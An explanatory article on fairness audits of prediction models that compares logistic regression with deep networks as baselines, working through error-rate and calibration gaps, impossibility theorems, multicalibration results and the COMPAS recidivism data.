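# Logistic regression and deep networks as baselines in fairness audits of prediction models

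## What a fairness audit measures, and what it compares with

A fairness audit checks whether a prediction model works differently for different groups of people, for instance by making more mistakes about women than about men or giving one race higher risk scores than another. Banks, courts, hospitals and schools use such models to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Auditors compare the estimates with what later happened in each group and usually report a gap in percentage points.

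A gap in error rates between groups doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a college trains a deep neural network to predict which students will fail a course, and offers a tutor to every student the network flags. An auditor finds that, among the students who failed, the network missed 40% in group A and 50% in group B. The network could be causing this 10-point gap in false negative rates. Alternatively, the college's records could contain less information about who is struggling in group B, in which case any model trained on them would miss more of those students. The college can replace the model if the network is at fault, but it needs better data if the records are.

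Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into noise, bias and variance. Noise $N$ is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Bias $B$, a statistical term with no moral meaning here, is the error that comes from a model class (the family of functions a training procedure chooses from) being too rigid to follow the true pattern. Variance $V$ is the error due to the accident of which people ended up in the training data. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

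$$\Gamma = \left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

Noise is very hard to estimate when there are many inputs. The basic argument for a comparison model is that it lets the auditor cancel the noise. If the auditor trains a second model on the same data and subtracts one model's gap from the other's, keeping the signs, only the differences in bias and variance remain. This is exact for squared error but approximate for error rates, where the weight on the noise depends on how often a model agrees with the best possible prediction.

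Chen and colleagues' census example suggests that the data are a source of unequal error rates. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Logistic regression and single decision trees gave similar results. Enlarging the random forest's training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap in false-negative rates by 40%.

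### The two models

Logistic regression, which economists call logit, adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)}}$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs (missed classes, earlier grades), each $\beta$ is the weight on one input, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The fraction converts any sum to a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. Training picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. One more missed class changes the sum by the same amount for every student.

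A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain form of deep network for data in tables, keeps the outer formula and replaces the weighted sum with something more elaborate. Zheng, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Equality of opportunity in travel behavior prediction with deep neural networks*, put the two side by side in this way. Written out layer by layer, the network is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Phi(x)}}, \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \;\dots,\quad \Phi(x) = w^\top h_m + c$$

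Each hidden layer $h$ is a list of units. Every unit computes its own weighted sum of the previous layer's values and then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without ReLU, the stacked weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network would be a logistic regression again. Because of ReLU, a unit can output zero until a student has missed five classes and then increase with each further absence, and a unit in the next layer can combine that output with another unit's. Zheng and colleagues used three hidden layers of 200 units each. With 20 inputs, this network has 84,801 weights and constants to fit, compared with 21 for the logistic regression.

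That comparison makes logistic regression look more limited than it is. If missed classes do more harm to students whose earlier grades were weak, a plain logistic regression can't express this, but it can once the analyst adds the product of the two inputs as a further input. Adding the square of an input lets its effect curve. Adding every square and every pairwise product to 20 inputs gives 230 terms, and the result is still a logistic regression with the same formula and training procedure. For a task on deaths in intensive care, Chen and colleagues gave a logistic regression 10,000 word frequencies from clinical notes. So a study that compares "linear" with "deep" is often comparing a model with few terms to one with many, and the analyst could have closed some of that gap by adding terms by hand.

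A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the true relation between inputs and outcome, and this can cause gaps between groups. For example, a straight line can follow a curve closely only over a short stretch. If most of the training data lie on one stretch and most of group B lies on another, the line will fit the first stretch well and fit group B poorly. A deep network may remove this problem, and so may adding a few squared terms to the logistic regression.

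### The gaps, computed from one pair of tables

Both models produce a probability, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which the college sends a tutor. For simplicity, suppose the network gives only two scores, 0.75 and 0.25, and the college flags everyone with 0.75.

| | Flagged (score 0.75) | Not flagged (score 0.25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, failed | 75 | 50 | 125 |
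| Group A, passed | 25 | 150 | 175 |
| Group B, failed | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Group B, passed | 25 | 225 | 250 |

The **selection-rate gap** is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. The network flags 100 of 300 students in group A (33.3%) and 100 of 400 in group B (25%), a gap of 8.3 percentage points. A gap of zero is called demographic parity.

**Error-rate gaps** compare groups only among people who had the same outcome. The false negative rate is the share of failing students whom the network missed. It was 40% in group A (50 of 125) and 50% in group B (75 of 150), which is the 10-point gap from the start. The true positive rate is the remaining share, 60% and 50%, so its gap is also 10 points. The false positive rate is the share of passing students whom the network flagged. It was 14.3% in group A (25 of 175) and 10% in group B (25 of 250),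 a gap of 4.3 points in the other direction. Researchers use the term "equality of opportunity" when true positive rates are equal across groups, and "equalized odds" when false positive rates are equal across groups as well.

**Calibration within groups** means that, in each group separately, a share $s$ of the people given score $s$ have the outcome. Of the students with a score of 0.75, 75 of 100 failed in group A and 75 of 100 in group B. Of those with a score of 0.25, 50 of 200 failed in group A and 75 of 300 in group B, which is a quarter in each. The network is therefore perfectly calibrated in both groups. It also classifies 75% of the students in each group correctly, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would find no difference between the groups.

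The same gap can pass one rule of thumb and fail another. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes two in common use. Researchers tend to accept a selection-rate gap below 10 percentage points, and US employment guidelines treat a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The college's selection rates of 25% and 33.3% differ by 8.3 points, which passes the first rule, but their ratio is 0.75, which fails the second.

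The false-negative gap is also uncertain because the samples are small. With 125 and 150 failing students, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the auditor could not rule out a true gap of zero. Retraining the same network from other random starting weights could also change the measured gap.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The college's network is calibrated but has unequal error rates, as can be expected when groups have different base rates. Here the base rate is the share of students who fail, which is 41.7% in group A and 37.5% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that when base rates differ, no imperfect score can meet all three of these conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for the positives of both groups, and the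 same average score for the negatives of both groups. They regard the last two as generalisations of equal false negative and false positive rates.

The reason fits in a few lines. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate $p$. Let $u$ be the average score of people who have the outcome and $v$ the average score of people who don't, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then in each group

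$$p = p\,u + (1-p)\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p\,(1-u) = (1-p)\,v$$

Two different values of $p$ can satisfy this only if $v = 0$ and $u = 1$, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how the score is computed, so it holds for logistic regression, a network of any depth or a panel of teachers. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximate versions of the conditions are subject to approximately the same limit.

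Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a parallel result for yes-or-no decisions through an identity that can be checked against the tables:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 75% in both of the college's groups. For group A the right-hand side is 125/175 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 14.3%, and for group B it is 150/250 × 1/3 × 0.5, or 10%. If PPV is equal and $p$ is not, at least one of the error rates has to differ. (Her definition of calibration is slightly looser than the one above. It asks only that a score mean the same thing in both groups, not that it equal the true share.)

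Suppose the college closes the false-negative gap by also flagging a random fifth of the low-scoring students in group B. That adds 60 students, 15 of whom will fail. The false negative rate in group B drops to 40%, the same as in group A. But the false positive rate in group B rises from 10% to 28%, twice the rate in group A, and only 56% of flagged students in group B will now fail, compared with 75% in group A. Some people would accept that trade-off when offering tutoring but not when deciding bail.

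The dispute began with bail and sentencing. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. Both statements were true. Because recorded reoffending was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white ones, a score that met Northpointe's standard was very likely to have unequal error rates. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that training for accuracy alone tends to bring a model closer to calibration within groups, which resembles Northpointe's standard, and further from equal error rates.

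When base rates differ between groups and the scores are calibrated, an error-rate gap is therefore not a sign of a defect in either model. But the theorems don't determine the size of the gap, and two calibrated models can have quite different gaps.

### Three things called a baseline

Papers on fairness use "baseline" for at least three different comparisons, often without specifying which. A logistic regression can be the baseline in any of them.

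A **reference model** is a simple model trained on the same data as the audited one, to check whether another model would show the gap too. If a logistic regression on the college's records misses 41% of the failing students in group A and 51% in group B, the 10-point gap probably comes from something it shares with the network, such as the records, the definition of failing or the cutoff. If it misses 44% and 47%, more of the network's gap may come from the network itself. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) uses this kind of comparison, with a simple and interpretable decision rule as the benchmark for a black-box model. A matching gap doesn't show that either model is fair, because if teachers grade group B more harshly, both models will learn the harsh grades.

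An **unmitigated model** is trained for accuracy alone and serves as the baseline for a fairness method. Comparing the two shows how much the method narrowed the gap between groups and how much it reduced accuracy, but only if nothing else differs between them. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued that much of the literature doesn't meet this condition. Researchers compared fairness methods built on different underlying models, so an apparent gain could come from a stronger underlying model. Cruz and Hardt proposed unprocessing, which takes a model trained under a fairness constraint and resets its cutoff in each group to the most accurate value. This recovers the corresponding unconstrained model, which is the proper baseline.

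The researchers trained about 11,000 models using logistic regression, neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting (decision trees built in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones). When they compared the methods on equal terms, the simplest one, which takes the most accurate model and sets a separate cutoff for each group, matched or beat every other method they could run. Their data were all tables, mostly from the US census, so the result may not carry over to images or text.

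The size of the gap in the unmitigated model also affects how effective a method appears. Narla applied one cutoff-adjusting method to logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting in eight evaluations. The method narrowed the selection-rate gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5. Four cases are few, and a gap already close to zero has little room to narrow. Still, choosing an unmitigated model with a large gap makes it easier to show an improvement.

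An **incumbent** is the score, rule or human practice that the audited model would replace. An audit compares the two to find out whether people would be better or worse off after the switch. Suppose the college now relies on teachers to nominate students for tutoring, and the teachers miss 45% of the failing students in group A and 65% in group B. The network would miss fewer students in both groups and halve the gap, from 20 points to 10. It can improve on the teachers in this way even if a logistic regression would do just as well.

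Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, call the incumbent the "benchmark model". They set a limit on average loss slightly above the incumbent's, then search for the models within that limit that have the smallest and largest disparities. This shows how the incumbent's disparity compares with the range achievable at similar performance. COMPAS had a larger disparity between black and white defendants than any of the comparably accurate models in their search.

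An incumbent can also be an earlier version of the same model. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, run the updated model and the original on the same people and subtract the old gap from the new one. They warn that a smaller gap may only mean that the better-served group is now served worse, so an audit should also report each group's rate. They also calculate that an original model with no true gap will appear to have one of about 2 points on average in samples of 500 and 2,000 people, because chance differences in either direction count as a gap. In their example, an update that widens the true gap by 5 points therefore appears, on average, to widen it by 3.

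Some fairness measures are defined without fixing the baseline. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) judges a model by how much it improves on a baseline predictor in each group, and the baseline can be the average outcome or a model already in use. That choice generally changes which model is rated fairest. If the baseline is a model already in use, the measure also does not separate how predictable a group's outcomes are from how well the old model was built.

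### A case from education

Knowledge tracing uses a student's past answers to predict whether they will answer the next question correctly. Tutoring software uses these predictions to decide what the student should practise and when to stop. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, describes each skill with four probabilities: that the student knew it beforehand, that they learn it with practice, that they slip despite knowing it, and that they guess right without knowing it. Deep networks have since become the state of the art.

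*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) states that nearly all the fairness evidence still concerns Bayesian knowledge tracing. That older evidence was fairly reassuring. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) found nearly equal performance across demographic groups. *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (Stinar, Lee, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) found no bias on average but some on particular skills.

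Dang and colleagues trained four kinds of deep network on 15.9 million answers to maths questions and compared pupils eligible for free school meals with pupils who were not. At a cutoff of 0.5, the larger of the two error-rate gaps was about 9 percentage points for all four networks. They also compared the groups without fixing a cutoff, by plotting each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cutoff moves and measuring the area between the two curves. The most accurate network, AKT, had the largest gap, 0.023 against 0.018 for each of the others. These gaps are small, but AKT's was still larger when they retrained it and one of the other networks from three random seeds.

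The other three networks receive only the skill that a question tests, while AKT also receives the question's identity and learns its difficulty. When the researchers removed the difficulty values and left the rest of AKT unchanged, its accuracy fell almost to the level of the others and its gap fell to 0.018. The extra gap therefore came with the extra information rather than with the rest of the architecture. Adding terms to a logistic regression might have a similar effect.

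The 9-point gap is harder to interpret. The researchers trained no Bayesian model on these pupils' data, so their results can't show whether a simpler method would have had the same gap, and the Bayesian audit by Stinar and colleagues used data from a different tutoring system.

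## What theory predicts when a flexible model replaces a linear one

With enough data, a deep network's predictions should be closer to the true probabilities than a plain logistic regression's. That tends to improve calibration within groups, but it can also increase the differences in error rates between groups.

### One input with three values

Suppose a college wants to admit applicants who will graduate, and trains its model on records from years when it admitted everyone. The only input, $x$, describes what an applicant studied at school: −1 for sciences only, 1 for arts only and 0 for a mixture. Specialists of either kind graduate 90% of the time and everyone else 30%. Half the applicants come from group A, where 80% specialised, and half from group B, where only 20% did because few of their schools allow it. In both groups the specialists split evenly between sciences and arts. Group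 is not an input and makes no difference to the graduation rate once $x$ is known. The college admits anyone with a score above 0.5.

Logistic regression puts a single weight on $x$. A positive weight would predict a higher graduation rate for arts specialists than for science specialists, and a negative one would do the reverse, but the two groups graduate at the same rate. The best weight is therefore zero, and the model predicts the overall graduation rate of 0.6 for everyone.

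A network with two hidden units can do better. ReLU($x$) equals 1 for arts specialists and 0 for everyone else, and ReLU($-x$) does the same for science specialists, so their sum picks out specialists of both kinds:

$$\Phi(x) = 3.045\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)] - 0.847$$

Converted to a probability, this is 0.9 for specialists and 0.3 for the rest, which are the true rates.

| Group A / group B | Logistic regression | Network |
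| --- | --- | --- |
| Share admitted | 100% / 100% | 80% / 20% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 92% / 43% |
| False positive rate | 100% / 100% | 36% / 3% |
| Calibration error | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0 / 0 |
| Accuracy | 78% / 42% | 86% / 74% |

The logistic regression has no error-rate gaps, but its score of 0.6 is too low for group A, where 78% graduate, and too high for group B, where 42% do. The network is calibrated in both groups and raises overall accuracy from 60% to 80%, with most of the gain in group B. It also rejects 57% of the people in group B who would have graduated, compared with 8% in group A.

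Replacing the logistic regression with the network opens a 49-point gap in true positive rates but removes a calibration error of 0.18 from each group, so an auditor's finding would depend on which of the two they measured. The logistic regression has equal error rates because it admits everyone, including the 58% of group B who will not graduate. The college could also admit everyone with the network by lowering the cutoff below 0.3, but no cutoff on the logistic regression's scores would separate specialists from the rest.

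The models differ because the linear one is misspecified, which has little to do with the network's depth. A logistic regression with $x^2$ as a second input gives exactly the network's scores.

### Excess risk and calibration

Liu and colleagues turned the calibration half of this example into a general bound. Their starting point is excess risk, which is how much larger a model's average loss is than that of the best possible predictor. The best predictor here uses the group as well as the inputs, even if the model being audited does not. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual outcome rate among people in the same group with the same score. If $L$ is the model's average loss and $L^*$ the best predictor's, then

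$$\text{calibration gap} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{L - L^*}{\kappa}}, \qquad \text{gap in group } g \le 2\sqrt{\frac{L - L^*}{p_g\,\kappa}}$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the population and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the loss. For squared loss $\kappa$ is 1, and for the logistic loss measured in bits it is about 2.9.

The bounds are loose enough to allow scores that few people would call calibrated. An excess squared loss of 0.0025 means that the scores typically miss the true probabilities by about 5 percentage points. The calibration gap could then be as large as 0.20 overall, and 0.32 in a group that makes up 10% of the population. A gap of 0.32 would mean, for example, a true rate of 82% among people with a score of 50%.

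For squared loss, a short argument gives a lower ceiling on the calibration gap. Excess squared loss is the average squared difference between the score and the true probability. Among people in the same group with the same score, the outcome rate is the average of their true probabilities, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The calibration gap therefore can't exceed the average absolute error, which can't exceed the square root of the excess loss. This lowers the ceiling from 0.20 to 0.05, and to 0.16 for the 10% group. (Liu and colleagues' constants also cover the sufficiency gap, a related measure of how much group membership adds to the information the score gives about the outcome.) In the admissions example, the logistic regression's excess loss is 0.09, so its calibration gap can be at most 0.30. It is 0.18 because some errors cancel. In group A, scores are 0.3 too low for 80%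 of applicants and 0.3 too high for the other 20%.

The square root relating the calibration gap to excess loss can't be removed. Liu and colleagues constructed cases where the excess loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of training examples $n$ grows, while the calibration gap shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. In these cases, a hundred times more data makes the gap at most ten times smaller, whatever the learning algorithm.

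A flexible model helps only if it reduces the excess risk. Part of that risk corresponds roughly to the bias and variance in Chen and colleagues' breakdown of error. Replacing a logistic regression with a network reduces the bias but may increase the variance. The rest arises when people with identical inputs have different outcome rates in different groups, and a network can't remove it. Suppose applicants with the same school record graduated 90% of the time in group A and 70% in group B, with equal numbers in each. Without knowing the group, the best prediction any model could make for these applicants is 0.8, which is 0.1 too low for group A and 0.1 too high for group B.

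Liu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression alone. They used census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and varied the number of inputs, the strength of the penalty on large weights and the size of the training set. Removing inputs or strengthening the penalty increased both the loss and the sufficiency gap, while adding training data reduced both. Leaving out the group variable made calibration only slightly worse. These results fit the theory, but because all the models were linear, they don't show what happens when a network replaces a linear model.

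### The floor under unequal error rates

Liu and colleagues also bounded the separation gap, which measures how far average scores differ between groups among people with the same outcome. Here the bound is from below:

$$\text{separation gap} \ge C \cdot Q - 2\sqrt{\frac{L - L^*}{\kappa}}$$

$Q$ is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. $C$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the best predictor can't explain. In the admissions example, the groups' base rates are 0.78 and 0.42 and the overall rate is 0.6, so $Q$ is 0.18. $C$ is 0.15/0.24, or 0.625, so the product $QC$ is 0.1125.

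The network has no excess loss, so its separation gap must be at least 0.1125, and its actual gap equals that lower bound. For the logistic regression, the bound is negative and so places no constraint on the gap, which is actually zero. The bound rises as the excess loss falls, but it becomes positive only once the model is already very good. At an excess loss of 0.0025, it is still only 0.0125. The result quantifies the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

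A floor on the gap doesn't determine whether the gap will grow or shrink. A poorly fitted linear model can start with a gap well above the floor, and a better fit may narrow it, as happens in a simulation from the travel survey research. The separation gap compares average scores, while auditors usually measure error rates at a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.25, the college's network would admit everyone and so have no error-rate gap, but its separation gap would still be 0.1125.

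### Simple scores and the disadvantaged group

In the admissions example, the cruder model admitted more of group B. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) concluded in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a score harms disadvantaged groups, which seems to contradict this result.

In their model, each applicant has a true value, such as the chance of graduating, which depends on the applicant's features but not on their group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the ratio of its members to the other group's members falls as true value rises. A decision-maker ranks applicants by a score and admits a fixed fraction from the top. Efficiency is the average true value of those admitted, and equity is the share of them from the disadvantaged group.

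A simple score sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell that cell's average true value. Each cell must fix the values of some features and allow any values for the rest, as in "everyone who took advanced maths", and at least one cell must contain people whose true values differ. Using a short decision tree or leaving out a variable produces cells like this.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every simple score, there is another that does at least as well on efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. The improvement comes from moving disadvantaged people with above-average values ahead of the rest of their cell, or advantaged people with below-average values behind the rest. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that such a move is always available, sometimes for only a fraction of the people with a given set of features.

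The college's logistic regression is an extreme case of a simple score because it puts every applicant in one cell. This treats arts and science specialists as one type, since their true values are equal. Suppose the college has places for only half its applicants. They all have the same score, so it holds a lottery, and on average 50% of places go to group B and 60% of those admitted graduate. If it instead admits the specialists from group B first and fills the remaining places by lottery, group B's share rises to 56% and the graduation rate rises to 63%.

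But the network does not produce this improved ranking. It ranks all the specialists first, so 90% of the people admitted graduate and only 20% come from group B. The theorem guarantees that some more complex score improves both the graduation rate and group B's share, but that score need not be the most accurate one. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own two-feature example, ranking by true value admits fewer disadvantaged applicants than a simple score does at some admission rates. The improved ranking for the college also requires knowing who belongs to group B. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that selectors commonly take some kinds of disadvantage into account, such as where an applicant lives, while the law forbids the use of others.

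Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem is more useful for choosing a baseline. When a score uses all the relevant features, adding group membership gives the decision-maker no new information. But when a score that ignores group puts people with different values in the same cell, splitting the cells by group increases efficiency and reduces equity. They connect this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in employer callbacks increased after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

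The same thing happens if the college adds group membership to its logistic regression. The weight on $x$ is still zero, so everyone in group A scores 0.78 and everyone in group B scores 0.42. At the original cutoff of 0.5, the college admits all of group A and none of group B. Accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, and the gap in true positive rates rises from zero to 100 points. Adding group membership to the network would not change its scores. An auditor would find that the network halves the gap if the reference model includes group membership, but creates the gap if the reference model leaves group membership out.

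Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem about simple models applies more naturally to a comparison between few inputs and many than to one between a linear model and a deep one trained on the same inputs. A logistic regression with ten yes-or-no inputs and unequal weights can give 1,024 different scores, one for every combination, so it need not put any two kinds of people in the same cell and may not be simple in their sense. Its scores may also be wrong, while the theorem assumes that each cell receives its true average. A network can be simple if it has few inputs. With three yes-or-no inputs, it can give at most eight scores, and if something else affects the outcome, each score averages over people with different true values.

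Their measure of equity is also narrow. With a fixed number of places, a larger share for an under-represented group means a smaller selection-rate gap, but it doesn't imply that error rates are more equal or that the scores are better calibrated.

### Calibration in many groups at once

A model can be calibrated for women and for older people but not for older women. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated in a large family of possibly overlapping groups at the same time. One common definition is that, for every function $c$ in some family,

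$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\big]\right| \le \gamma$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $f(x)$ is the score and $\gamma$ is the permitted error. The function $c$ picks out the people to check, such as older women with scores between 0.6 and 0.7.

A score close enough to the true probabilities passes every check of this kind, but in practice no one expects a model to be that close. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that a network can be approximately multicalibrated even if its scores are far from the truth. The result covers every group that a network with $k$ units can identify. For all but a limited number of sizes $n$, it holds for any network with $n$ units whose squared loss is close to the lowest possible at that size.

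The proof uses the fact that a corrected network is itself a network. Suppose a small network identifies a group in which the large network's scores are too low. Adding a multiple of the small network's output to the large network's score corrects part of the error and lowers the loss. The corrected network has $k+2$ more units. So if a network has a serious calibration error, the lowest achievable loss must drop noticeably when the size increases by $k+2$. Squared loss lies between 0 and 1, so there can't be many such drops. For a permitted error of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ (ignoring any shortfall in training), the guarantee fails at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes.

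A logistic regression can't incorporate corrections in this way. If the college adds 0.3 to the score of every specialist, the new score is no longer a logistic regression in $x$. Błasiok and colleagues note that the logistic regression with the lowest loss need not be calibrated even in the population as a whole. Linear models do have a weaker property called multiaccuracy. If group membership is an input, the average score in each group matches the group's outcome rate, although the outcome rate among people with a particular score may still differ from that score.

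The guarantee for networks is weak at realistic sizes. If a 100-unit network can identify the groups, and the auditor wants an average error of at most 0.1 in a group that makes up 10% of the population, then $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$. With those values, the guarantee could fail at up to 1.02 million network sizes. Błasiok and colleagues call their model "highly unrealistic" because it assumes unlimited data and computing power, and they don't show that ordinary training methods find a network with near-minimal loss. The theorem also covers only groups that can be identified from the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that fairness requires no extra work.

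Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the theorem also gives no way to work out which groups a particular network covers. They studied a procedure that trains a sequence of models, each of which takes the previous model's score as an extra input. The procedure's guarantee depends on which corrections the models can express. The final model is multiaccurate if they can shift the scores of a whole group, and multicalibrated, once its scores are rounded, if they can shift the scores of only those group members whose current score falls in a given range. A linear formula can make the first kind of correction but not the second, which needs a sharp change at the ends of the range.

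### Tests across model classes

In theory, networks should be better calibrated across groups wherever a linear model fits badly. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They trained six kinds of model on five tabular datasets, measured calibration error in 10 to 20 groups per dataset, and checked whether algorithms designed to enforce multicalibration could reduce the error in the worst group. The results below are for the uncorrected models on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, with 11,079 people in 14 overlapping groups defined by age, race, region and income. Each result includes the standard deviation over five random splits of the training data.

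| Model | Calibration error in worst group | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 ± 0.003 | 86.6% |
| MLP | 0.086 ± 0.015 | 86.4% |
| Random forest | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 86.3% |
| Decision tree | 0.166 ± 0.012 | 85.0% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 ± 0.006 | 85.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 ± 0.011 | 71.4% |

The logistic regression and the MLP are indistinguishable in both accuracy and the worst group's calibration. This is compatible with the theory, since the network's extra flexibility did not improve accuracy and there was probably little misspecification to correct. An auditor can make the same check on any dataset by comparing the two models' losses. Excess risk is unobservable, but the difference between the models' losses equals the difference between their excess risks. If the network's loss is no lower than the logistic regression's, the theory gives no reason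 to expect the network to be better calibrated.

The other rows show that flexibility does not reliably predict calibration. A single decision tree is much more flexible than a logistic regression, but its worst-group error was twice as large. The support vector machine was linear, like the logistic regression, and almost as accurate, but Hansen and colleagues treated its yes-or-no outputs as probabilities of 1 and 0, which are bound to be badly calibrated.

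On MEPS, the multicalibration algorithms produced no statistically significant improvement for logistic regression, MLPs or random forests. On three of the other datasets, they reduced these models' worst-group error by at most 0.01. The exception was HMDA, a set of US mortgage applications, where they reduced it by 0.03 to 0.07. All three kinds of model benefited there, so the HMDA result doesn't favour the network over logistic regression either.

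Some of the remaining error is sampling noise. One of the smaller MEPS groups, people aged 65 to 79, has 977 members, of whom about 195 would be in the test set. The outcome rate in a sample of that size has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and taking the worst of 14 groups picks out the largest chance deviations. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that estimates from finite samples are mainly noise unless they account for such deviations. Their measure divides each group's calibration error by the amount expected from chance alone before taking the maximum. With or without this adjustment, the 0.003 difference between the MLP and the logistic regression is far too small to interpret.

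Larger networks trained on images and text had more room for improvement. In five of six experiments, a multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst-group error, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model that looks for cancer in tissue slides. For DistilBERT, a language model trained to detect toxic comments, the algorithm reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043. But isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts all scores with a single rising curve and ignores groups, reduced it to 0.032, so much of the problem was poor calibration overall. These results show that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the multicalibration that Błasiok and colleagues derived for ideal training. Hansen and colleagues trained no logistic regression on the images or text, so their comparison between model classes covers only tabular data.

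All these tests assume that the outcomes are recorded correctly for everyone. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) studied models trained on weaker information, such as a list of confirmed positive cases and a pool of people whose outcomes are unknown. These models were often less well calibrated than models trained on complete records. A flexible model fitted to incomplete records may therefore lose the advantage that theory predicts.

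*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating how far a model is from multicalibration can take more computation than training a new multicalibrated model. This happens when the family of groups is too large to list, such as all the groups a small decision tree could describe. With 14 named groups, as in the MEPS data, an auditor can check each one.

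## Recidivism: a two-feature logistic regression beside COMPAS

Northpointe (now Equivant) keeps the formula for its COMPAS risk score secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the tool takes in answers to 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

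For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a recidivist. They treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Their counts for 7,214 defendants, 6,150 of them black or white, give these rates:

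| COMPAS, cutoff at 5 | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Sampling error can't explain the 21-point gap, which has a rough 95% interval of 18 to 25 points. The size of the gap depends on the cutoff. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a smaller difference but a larger ratio.

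ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression, but used it to predict who would get a medium or high COMPAS score, not as a reference model for predicting who would reoffend. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get such a score than white defendants of the same age group and sex with the same criminal history, charge level and later record. That estimate assumes that each prior offence adds the same amount to the regression's weighted sum. If the tenth offence affects the COMPAS score differently from the first, the regression could wrongly attribute some of the effect of prior offences to race.

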